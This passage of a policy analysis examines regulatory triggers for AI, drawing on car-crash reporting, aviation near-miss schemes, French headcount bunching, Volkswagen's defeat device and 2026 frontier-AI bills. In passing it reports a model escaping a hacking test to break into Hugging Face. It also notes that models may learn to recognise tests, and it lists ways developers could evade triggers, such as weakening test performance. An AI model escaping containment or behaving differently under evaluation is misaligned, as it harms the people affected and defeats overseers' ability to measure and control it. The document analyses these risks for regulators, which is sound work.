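How much Waymo's record on deaths proves therefore depends heavily on how one counts two accidents. The comparison with human drivers is rough in any case, because the human figure covers every kind of road while Waymo drives mostly in cities. Some of Waymo's miles also come from older versions of its software.

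The evidence on injuries is much better than on deaths, because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that they do better than human drivers. Waymo's cars have been in crashes that injured people, but its published comparisons show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance. A regulator that tracks common, minor harms can learn something useful years before there is enough data on deaths, provided that the rates of minor harms and deaths tend to rise and fall together.

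To rule out a rate of one serious harm per 100 million conversations, a chatbot developer needs 300 million conversations without one. A popular chatbot may have that many within days, but it is hard to know that none of them led to serious harm. If people report only a share *r* of the harms, *n* conversations with no reports show only that the rate is below 3/(*rn*). At 6%, the reporting rate in the median drug study, that limit is 50/*n*, so the developer would need about 5 billion conversations with no reports.

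A record without catastrophes is almost no evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Ten years without one rule out only a yearly probability above about 26%, and even 25% would be far too high.

### Counts without a denominator

Most incident systems count failures but not the number of times a system worked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. NHTSA's first release of data from the crash order, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Tesla accounted for 273 of them. The agency warned against comparing manufacturers, because Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most and its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained.

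A made-up example shows how far this can mislead:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 500 million | 50 million |
| Crashes | 250 | 50 |
| Share the company learns about | 90% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 225 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Real crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Company A's cars crash half as often, but the company looks more than 20 times worse by the number of reports and more than twice as bad by the reported rate. An inquiry triggered by reports would therefore target the company that monitors its product properly.

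Under SB 53, an incident report must include the date, a description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Developers don't have to disclose how many people use the model or how much work it does, so the state's yearly summary will probably give the number of incidents without the usage data needed to calculate a rate.

### Who or what caused it?

Reporting duties often depend on cause. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. But causes are hard to trace when a person makes the final decision. If a radiologist and a program both miss a stroke, the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis and may never mention the program.

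Developers may not recognise incidents caused by their own AI agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face did not know where the intruder came from, while OpenAI had logs that could have explained the intrusion. A reporting system that takes reports from victims as well as developers has a better chance of connecting their evidence. California lets the public report critical safety incidents, although the state does not have to review these reports.

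The crash order requires a company to report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, regardless of cause or fault. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid reporting by having its software hand control back to the driver just before impact. The rule also produces many irrelevant reports, such as those about taxis hit by other vehicles while waiting at a light. That seems acceptable, since an official can set aside an irrelevant report in minutes but cannot look into a crash that was never reported.

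An AI version of the 30-second rule might require a developer to report any intrusion in which its model took part, without first deciding whether the model "materially contributed" to harm.

### Near misses

Even the crash order misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In autumn 2025, video showed a Waymo taxi in Atlanta driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. There was no crash and nobody was hurt, so the order did not apply, and NHTSA opened its inquiry because of news coverage. The school district in Austin then found about 20 similar cases in footage from its buses. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to change their software.

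The aviation industry learned the value of reporting near misses after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it didn't have to warn pilots at other airlines.

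The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots did not like admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out some other way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

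In 2001 Denmark made incident reporting compulsory and confidential for air traffic controllers, and protected those who reported from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law changed several things at once, so immunity may not explain the whole increase, but the number of mistakes surely did not rise 60-fold.

Drawing on this experience, Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best for risks that both companies and regulators want to reduce, or where the law gives some protection to those who report. They also recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

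Advocates of incident reporting mainly argue that it can reveal dangers nobody thought to list. A compute threshold or a list of high-risk uses cannot do this, because someone has to choose the danger first. But the benefit depends on an open definition, such as the device rule's "malfunction". SB 53's four categories are a closed list, so in practice the law collects evidence about dangers the legislature already had in mind. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as generating evidence for future policy. The four categories serve that aim badly because they leave out the break-in at Hugging Face.

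Aviation's bargain would be harder to make with AI companies. It protects individual pilots, and there are hundreds of thousands of them, so removing a name hides who made the mistake. Frontier developers are so few that a report of a model escaping from a hacking test and breaking into Hugging Face would identify OpenAI even without its name. A state could still promise not to use a prompt and complete report as grounds for a penalty, while punishing concealment as federal prosecutors did with Cruise. It would also have to decide whether that promise protects the company from lawsuits by people its model harmed. Pilots' immunity has never protected airlines from such lawsuits.

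## How do firms avoid triggers, and what has stopped them?

Firms can avoid a trigger by not looking for a problem or not reporting it. Cruise, for example, reported its crash on time but left out the worst part. Firms can also stay just below a threshold, split up or relabel their activities, or perform well only during tests. AI rules are too new to have produced much evidence on these tactics, so most of the evidence comes from labour, customs and pollution law.

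### Staying just below the line

When French companies reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council to represent staff, form a health and safety committee, and share profits with employees. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French tax records and found far more manufacturers with 49 employees than with 50. Of the firms with 49, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

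The spike in French firms reporting 49 employees is weak evidence that firms stop hiring to avoid the law, because the headcounts came from the firms' own tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated them from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike disappeared. Many of the firms had more than 49 employees and were declaring too few.

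Some of the errors were probably innocent, since about half of the firms just below the threshold also declared too few employees. But the share jumped to about 70% at 50 employees, and careless counting would not explain why leaving out one employee became more common at exactly 50, leaving out two at 51, and so on.

Companies could declare too few employees with little risk, because the figure did not affect their taxes and inspectors had little reason to check it. Doing so was also effective, because the law bases the duties on a more complicated count that is not public, so unions and staff often rely on the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the real size passed 49.

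Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, partly because investment per worker also rises near the threshold. But a firm with 52 employees that declares 49 will appear to invest 6% more per worker than it does, so misreporting could explain that rise too.

The spike is also an unreliable measure of how burdensome the duties are. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. *Size-dependent regulations* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) estimated a one-time cost of about one year's average salary, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%.

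Some firms do change whom they hire to avoid a trigger. Chile requires companies with 20 or more female workers to provide childcare, and *Men women and capital* (Lafortune, 2025) found strong evidence that manufacturers stop hiring women when they have 18 or 19. The pattern is clearest in recent years, when enforcement has been tougher. Better enforcement may therefore have led firms to hire fewer women instead of filing false reports, which is worse for the women who don't get the jobs.

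A developer's count of its own training compute is more like the French tax return, because outsiders can rarely check it. The EU also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer whose true total was 1.4 × 10^25 operations could report 0.98 × 10^25, just under the threshold, without breaking the accuracy rule. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

### Splitting and relabelling

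A French company that wanted 50 employees could instead form two companies of 25. Garicano and colleagues found the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees even among independent firms, so splitting cannot explain all of it. But the drop was smaller when they counted each corporate group as one firm, which suggests that some groups had divided their staff to keep each subsidiary small. Splitting creates extra work, since each company needs its own accounts and must show that it really operates separately.

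Relabelling a product can be a cheap way to avoid a trigger. The United States charges a 25% tariff on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles. From 2009 to 2013, Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with inexpensive rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats from many of them after they cleared customs. On a van worth $20,000, the seats would have saved $4,500 in tariffs. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the vans counted as cargo vans even with the seats in, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's penalty claims.

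AI companies have similar options. Distillation can split the computation behind a capable model between two models. A statement that a chatbot is not for medical use could be as superficial as Ford's rear seats, and it costs less and doesn't need to be removed later.

### Passing only the test

In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was introducing stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that help form harmful ozone. Its engineers realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would want to buy, so they decided to cheat, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

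Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver followed a published sequence of speeds, and Volkswagen's software recognised it. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Around 2012, parts of some cars began to fail, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was overstressing the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. The new software also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

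By then, researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions on real roads in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) describe fitting portable equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on a variety of routes. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

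The study showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen blamed technical faults while officials from California and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against supervisors' instructions, told the Californian officials that the cars treated emissions differently on rollers and on the road. The EPA formally accused the company on 18 September, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. It agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

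The EPA had seen the same trick in the 1990s from makers of truck engines. Their engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The manufacturers programmed the engines to pass the test, but to save fuel on long drives by polluting more. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled in 1998 for $83 million.

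In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash conclude that the EPA could have anticipated Volkswagen's cheating. They argue that a rule requiring a result is only as good as the test for that result. Such rules let companies choose their own methods, which is usually considered the rules' main advantage, but this freedom also lets companies find ways to pass the test while defeating its purpose. Coglianese and Nash want regulators to think through these tactics before a rule takes effect and keep looking for them afterward.

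That is good advice, but it only weakly supports prescribing equipment instead. Volkswagen's cars had emission controls, but the software turned them down. A rule that required the same equipment without measuring emissions would have been even easier to satisfy.

A test can also miss pollution when no firm cheats. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* explains that the federal truck test left out long idling and slow driving, when the exhaust can become too cool for the emission controls to work properly. An engine could therefore pass the test and still pollute heavily in a traffic jam.

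When an AI benchmark is published, as the driving sequence was, a developer can train a model on similar questions until it does well on the benchmark and not much else. Proving intent could be harder than it was with Volkswagen. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected the test, but a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone planning it.

### Not looking and not reporting

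A duty that starts when a company discovers a problem can make discovery expensive. Suppose a manufacturer thinks there is a 10% chance that its product has a defect. A test costs $1 million, and finding the defect would trigger a $100 million recall. If the manufacturer doesn't test, any defect still has a 20% chance of coming to light, which would cost $300 million.

| Choice | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected cost |
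|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 + (10% × 100) | $11 million |
| Don't test | 10% × 20% × 300 | $6 million |

The manufacturer saves $5 million on average by not testing, even though the test costs little. Testing would be less expensive only if the chance of a defect coming to light rose above 37%, or if the expected penalty for skipping the test exceeded $5 million.

A company can also avoid a trigger by not reaching a conclusion about what it has found, as General Motors (GM) shows. American carmakers must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. GM sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position during driving and stop the airbags from working. Its training materials discouraged staff from using words such as "defect" and "dangerous", according to NHTSA (2014). A team met about the switch on 17 December 2013 but did not agree to report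 it, and did not meet again until 31 January 2014.

NHTSA had looked into airbag failures in some of these cars in 2007 and 2010. Each time it decided it had too little data to open a formal investigation, according to the US Department of Transportation. GM later admitted to NHTSA that it had broken the law by failing to give notice, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM's staff already knew a good deal about the switch, so the case is better evidence of delayed reporting than of a refusal to measure. Air pollution monitoring provides better evidence of a refusal to measure. American cities can face costly requirements if their air is too dirty, and local agencies run many of the monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The study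 then checked more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. The statistics cannot prove why a particular monitor was off, but random breakdowns should not be more common on polluted days.

Criminal law partly addresses deliberate ignorance. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, explains that courts may treat people who deliberately avoid learning that their conduct is criminal as if they had known. Otherwise, criminals would benefit from staying ignorant. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, goes further and argues that liability rules should make companies investigate the widespread harms they may be causing, with chemicals as the main example. Wagner's approach seems more practical for AI, because it is easier to show that a developer skipped a required test than that it skipped an optional one to stay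 ignorant.

### Which defences worked?

The most successful defence in these cases was a second measurement that the company did not control. Payroll records exposed the French headcounts, and portable equipment exposed Volkswagen. In both cases, regulators did not have to guess how the company was cheating. The Volkswagen settlement also required the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment.

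Measurement in real use still came late, as Volkswagen had been selling the cars since the 2009 model year. Such measurement also suits some AI systems better than others. A regulator could send fictitious CVs to a hiring tool through an ordinary employer's account, and neither the vendor nor the software could distinguish them from real ones. Testing a model through an ordinary account would reveal much less about its ability to design weapons, because the public version may refuse the request.

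Random timing makes inspections harder to game at little extra cost. Some American air monitors take a reading every sixth day on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to show that the air near these monitors is significantly worse on the other five days. The difference comes from cutting pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risks breaking the limit.

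If inspectors take readings every sixth day, a polluter that complies on those days is never caught. If each day instead had an independent one-in-six chance of a reading, the average number of readings would be the same, but a polluter that violated the rules on 25 days out of 30 would have only about a 1% chance, (5/6)^25, of escaping detection that month. Inspectors may also need to vary where they take readings. *Under the Spotlight* describes research showing that Chinese local governments have concentrated their clean-up efforts around monitoring stations.

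There is also direct evidence that random inspections reduce harm. California's workplace safety agency inspects some firms in dangerous industries at random. A 2012 study in *Science* by Levine, Toffel and Johnson found that injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected firms compared with similar uninspected firms. Part of that effect probably came from inspectors finding hazards the firms had missed, rather than from catching cheats.

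Outside monitors can become less reliable when those they monitor give them other business. China's central government transferred air monitoring stations from local governments to private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments then bought more goods and services from the firms monitoring them. The chance of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%, according to a presentation of the paper. After these purchases, reported levels of fine particles fell by 6%, while satellite measurements did not change. Auditors of AI systems face similar pressure if the company they audit can choose them, pay them or offer them other work.

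Anti-avoidance rules let a court look past the form of an arrangement, as the appeals court did with Ford's seats. They work best when the arrangement has no plausible purpose besides avoidance. A company may have several good reasons to split off its research team, so a fixed rule that counts affiliates together is easier to enforce than an inquiry into motives. Neither kind of rule stops a company from actually staying small, and usually neither should.

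Requiring monitoring addresses the incentive not to look, but the Jersey City monitor was already part of a compulsory system, so the requirement also needs a rule for missing data. For example, a regulator could treat an unexplained gap as a bad result, which would remove any advantage from switching the monitor off. Under the same rule, an AI developer that skipped a required test would have to apply the safeguards for a model that had failed it.

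Whistleblowers can explain suspicious measurements, as Volkswagen's employee did, and reveal problems that no outsider is measuring. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai had fired Kim. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation but offers no reward. Protection is worth having because it costs little, but a regulator should not rely on someone coming forward, because we cannot tell from known cases how many other people kept quiet.

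The table below applies this evidence to AI. "Documented" means there is a reported case involving an AI system, whether or not the company was trying to avoid a duty. The costs are rough judgements. All three documented cases involve systems already in use, but this may only be because the rules in those cases are older.

| AI trigger | Cheapest way to avoid it | Cost of avoiding it | Matching defence | Basis |
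|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Leave borderline work out of the count | Low | Compare with data-centre records | Analogy: French headcounts |
| Company size or research spending | Move research into a separate firm | Moderate | Count affiliates together | Analogy: French corporate groups |
| Pretraining loss | Make the model worse at predicting some test tokens | Low | Independent test on secret text | Analogy: Volkswagen |
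| Evaluation results | Test with too little effort or too few tokens | Low | Required tests, repeated by outsiders with larger budgets | Analogy: Jersey City monitor |
| Number of users | Define "user" narrowly | Low | Count everyone the company cannot rule out | Analogy: Zalando |
| Input variables | Use other variables that predict the banned one | Low | Test the model's decisions | Analogy: Ford's relabelled vans |
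| Disparities | Don't measure them | Very low | Required testing, backed by inspections | Documented: lenders that skip tests of credit models |
| Intended purpose | Disclaim the regulated use | Very low | Look at design, marketing and real use | Analogy: Ford's rear seats |
| Use in decisions about people | Keep the audit private, so outsiders see only null compliance | Very low | Inspect employers and get customer lists from vendors | Documented: New York hiring tools |
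| Incidents | Leave out the damaging facts | Low unless discovered | Compulsory updates, and reports from victims and staff | Documented: Cruise |

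## How can triggers be combined and kept up to date?

Most easy ways to avoid a trigger work against only that trigger. A developer that leaves borderline work out of its compute count can't hide an injury that way, and an employer that keeps its audit private can't stop a rejected applicant from suing. A law with several triggers is therefore harder to avoid, provided that each one leads to something useful.

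### From filter to test to incident

Heim and Koessler and the California Report both treat compute as a first filter and let test results decide most of the safeguards. Adding observed outcomes gives a sequence:

1. A cheap early fact, such as compute, spending or intended purpose, selects systems for testing.
2. The test results determine the safeguards.
3. Incidents or disparities reopen the question, including for systems that the early trigger missed.

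The early trigger can be crude, because a false alarm only means that the developer runs an unnecessary test. The tests have to be accurate, because their results determine who must pay for expensive safeguards. Outcome triggers need an open-ended definition so that they cover dangers nobody thought to test for.

Existing laws are weakest at prompting reassessment. Under California's SB 53, for example, an incident report does not oblige anyone to test the model again. For outside audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when an assumption stops being true. If an auditor judged a model safe on the assumption that customers could not retrain it, that judgment would expire as soon as the company let them, without anyone having to prove harm. Brundage and colleagues would combine such reviews with periodic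 checks of things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring of things that change daily.

Monitoring could also cover the long period between a model's training and its first serious incident. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts training compute as a first screen but notes that a model can make up for a smaller training run by making many attempts at a task. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These methods are also less effective when people run downloaded models on their own machines, so they suit models that customers reach through a large provider.

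### What a second trigger saves

In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, an early trigger alone cost $76 million over a year: $28 million to scrutinise the 28 systems it flagged, and $48 million of harm from the two hazardous systems it missed. Suppose we add an outcome trigger that catches those two after six months. They do $24 million of harm instead of $48 million, and scrutinising them costs $2 million, so the total falls to $54 million.

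With a lag of *L* months, the total in millions of dollars is 30 + 4*L*. Only two hazardous systems are left to find, so each month of delay costs $4 million, compared with $20 million for an outcome trigger alone. The combination is cheaper than the outcome trigger alone if the lag is above 1.25 months, and cheaper than the early trigger alone if the lag is below 11.5 months.

A screening test can reduce the cost further. Suppose each of the 28 flagged systems first takes a $200,000 test, and only those that fail get the full $1 million of scrutiny. If all eight hazardous systems and two harmless ones fail, the total falls to $41.6 million. But if one hazardous system passes and then does harm for six months, almost all of that saving disappears.

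| Policy | Cost over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Outcome trigger alone, six-month lag | $130 million |
| Early trigger alone | $76 million |
| Both | $54 million |
| Both, with a screening test that misses one hazardous system | $53.6 million |
| Both, with a screening test that misses none | $41.6 million |

These figures leave out the cost of looking for harm. The outcome trigger saves $22 million, so it is not worth adding if monitoring and reporting cost more than about $306,000 a year for each of the 72 systems that the early trigger did not flag. The saving also depends on someone noticing the harm. If victims never report either of the missed systems, the total goes back to $76 million. This could easily happen, because victims may also fail to recognize harm from a system that looks harmless to a regulator.

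### "And" or "or"

Lawmakers can also combine two early triggers, and the results depend on whether a system has to meet both or only one. Suppose a second early trigger is as accurate as the one in the example, so each catches eight of the ten hazardous systems and flags 20 of the 90 harmless ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Systems face scrutiny if they meet | Hazardous systems caught | Harmless systems flagged | Cost over 12 months |
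|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger | 9.6 | 36 | $55 million |
| One trigger, used alone | 8 | 20 | $76 million |
| Both triggers | 6.4 | 4 | $97 million |

Requiring both triggers works worse than using one alone, because missing a hazardous system costs far more than a false alarm. Requiring both would become the better choice only if scrutiny cost more than about $2.2 million per system. Real triggers such as compute and revenue tend to cover the same companies, so the differences would be smaller in practice.

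California's strictest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. Requiring both is a reasonable way to spare small companies from heavy duties, but it works poorly for choosing which models to test. In the EU, a model can qualify as posing systemic risk either through its compute or through a decision by the European Commission.

### Correcting a trigger after the law has passed

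The Commission's power to designate models is the broadest correction in any of these laws. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, it considers a model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, test results, reach among businesses and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model, but the Commission decides whether to designate it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

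The Commission can also amend the 10^25 figure without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It has not yet done so. Its powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests designation will be slow. The Commission took more than ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published a user count far above that act's fixed threshold, and designation under Annex XIII requires a judgment on several criteria.

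California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers could know earlier that the law covers them, whether the definitions could be simpler, and whether outsiders could verify them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and changing the definitions would require a new law.

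On 4 December 2026, less than a month before that deadline, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had called that threshold "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53, and had warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The department now has to reconcile two of its instructions, because the 10^26 threshold is simple but no longer identifies frontier models.

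American medical device law instead lets makers get changes approved in advance. Normally, a significant change to an authorised device triggers a new FDA review. This rule suits a pacemaker better than software that improves with new data. Under a law passed in 2022, the maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, changes within it need no new application.

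For example, a plan for stroke-detection software might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as the program still catches at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If a new version caught only 93%, the maker could not release it under the plan. The FDA used this method before the law. In 2020 it authorised Caption Health's software, which guides people taking heart ultrasounds, along with a plan for modifying it later.

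The 2022 law also guards against one kind of gradual decline. A company seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version changed under a plan.

A compute law could borrow the idea by fixing in advance how its threshold will move. For example, it could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, this approach kept the number of covered models nearly constant. Legislators would not have to pass a new law each time the largest run grew. However, regulators would need to know the size of that run, which developers often keep secret. A small developer would need the same information to be sure whether the law covered its own model.

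### The federal proposals of 2026

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), stacks its triggers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as a co-sponsor, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Larger companies would have further duties:

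| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI spending over the past 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing review by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

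The bill would also let evidence about a particular model trigger intervention. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full written finding.

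Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, recommends a lower compute threshold. It would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if they also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says the draft bill it circulated in Congress that autumn represents the framework's proposals.

The difference affects two of the imaginary companies used earlier to compare size tests. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the leading developer with efficient training at all, because its largest model took only 8 × 10^25 operations. The start-up with no revenue and $2 billion in research spending would get only the lightest duties, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Anthropic's framework would cover both companies, since it accepts either revenue or spending. Neither proposal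 would cover the small, skilled laboratory.

The FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly than Anthropic's framework or California's law. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured, and requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified if the models involved had used more than 10^26 operations. The other two count loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and they allow 15 days to report it.

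The leaked draft also makes it harder to stop a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block one only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers but would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence.

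Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He also said the danger threshold came from California law and probably needed another look. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that blocking has to come before argument, because some mistakes with frontier models cannot be undone. The FRONTIER Act's time limits address both concerns well. Under a 45-day order, a false alarm is expensive for the company but temporary, so the government can act on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need.

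The FRONTIER Act's largest flaw is that the official in charge of its thresholds could only raise them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, a model with the ability that takes 10^26 operations at one review would need only about 3 × 10^24 at the next. Only Congress could lower the threshold to cover such a model. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, let the Secretary of Energy propose any new definition, subject to Congress's approval.

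Anthropic's framework calls for an annual review and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be needed. The draft bill seems less flexible, since Hashim reports that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Both bills would also override state frontier laws such as SB 53, so states could not easily fill a gap left by a federal numerical threshold.

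### One system under many laws

A hypothetical company shows how the triggers work together. The firm has $300 million in annual revenue and spends well under $1 billion on research. In January 2028, when the EU's rules for hiring software are due to be in force, it releases a model in Europe and the United States. Training used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company's larger model generated a tenth of the training text. The firm sells the model as a general chatbot and as a tool that scores job applicants.

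In month 6, an employer finds that the screen has shortlisted 30% of 1,000 men and 21% of 1,000 women. In month 8, the chatbot gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine, and the user ends up in hospital.

| When | Duties that apply | Duties that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | EU documentation for general-purpose models; systemic-risk duties only if the larger model's work counts | Frontier laws in California and New York; the FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it |
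| Before sale for hiring | EU duties for high-risk systems, including registration; in Colorado, documents for employers | |
| Before an employer uses it | Notice to applicants in Colorado; an audit and notice in New York City if the score carries enough weight | |
| Month 6: disparity | In the EU, an incident report if the disparity breaks discrimination law; in the US, the employer must justify it if an applicant sues | A duty to report it under the Colorado or New York City law |
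| Month 8: injury | In the EU, an incident report only if the model has systemic risk | Incident reporting in California and New York; medical device reporting |

The stated purpose triggers most of the firm's duties. Because the firm sells the screen for hiring, it must check its data and manage risks before any European employer uses it. If it had sold only the chatbot and left employers to adapt it, those duties could have fallen on the employers instead.

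The disparity is clear, with a ratio of 0.70 and a z-score of 4.6, but its legal effect varies. In the EU, a serious incident includes a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so someone must first decide whether the gap is unlawful or justified. If it is a serious incident, the employer must tell the firm, which then has at most 15 days to report it. In New York City, the employer's existing audit stays valid until it is a year old. The employer would have to publish the ratio from the next audit but could keep using the screen. An applicant could sue under Title VII but would first have to learn about the gap.

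The injury is harder to catch because the EU's incident rule for high-risk systems covers the hiring screen, not the chatbot the user was talking to. The rule for general-purpose models applies only if the model has systemic risk. The compute used in the firm's own training is 10% below the EU threshold for that. If the compute used to generate the larger model's text also counts, the total is about 1.05 × 10^25 operations and the firm must report. Whether the firm has to tell a European regulator that a user was hospitalized could therefore depend on how it accounts for a tenth of its training text.

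The Commission could remove that doubt by designating the model, perhaps because thousands of businesses use it. But a designation made after month 8 would help only with later incidents. In the United States, the model is too small to fall under the frontier laws, and the chatbot is not a medical device if the firm never intended it as one. The user can still sue, and American authorities may first learn of the problem from the lawsuit.

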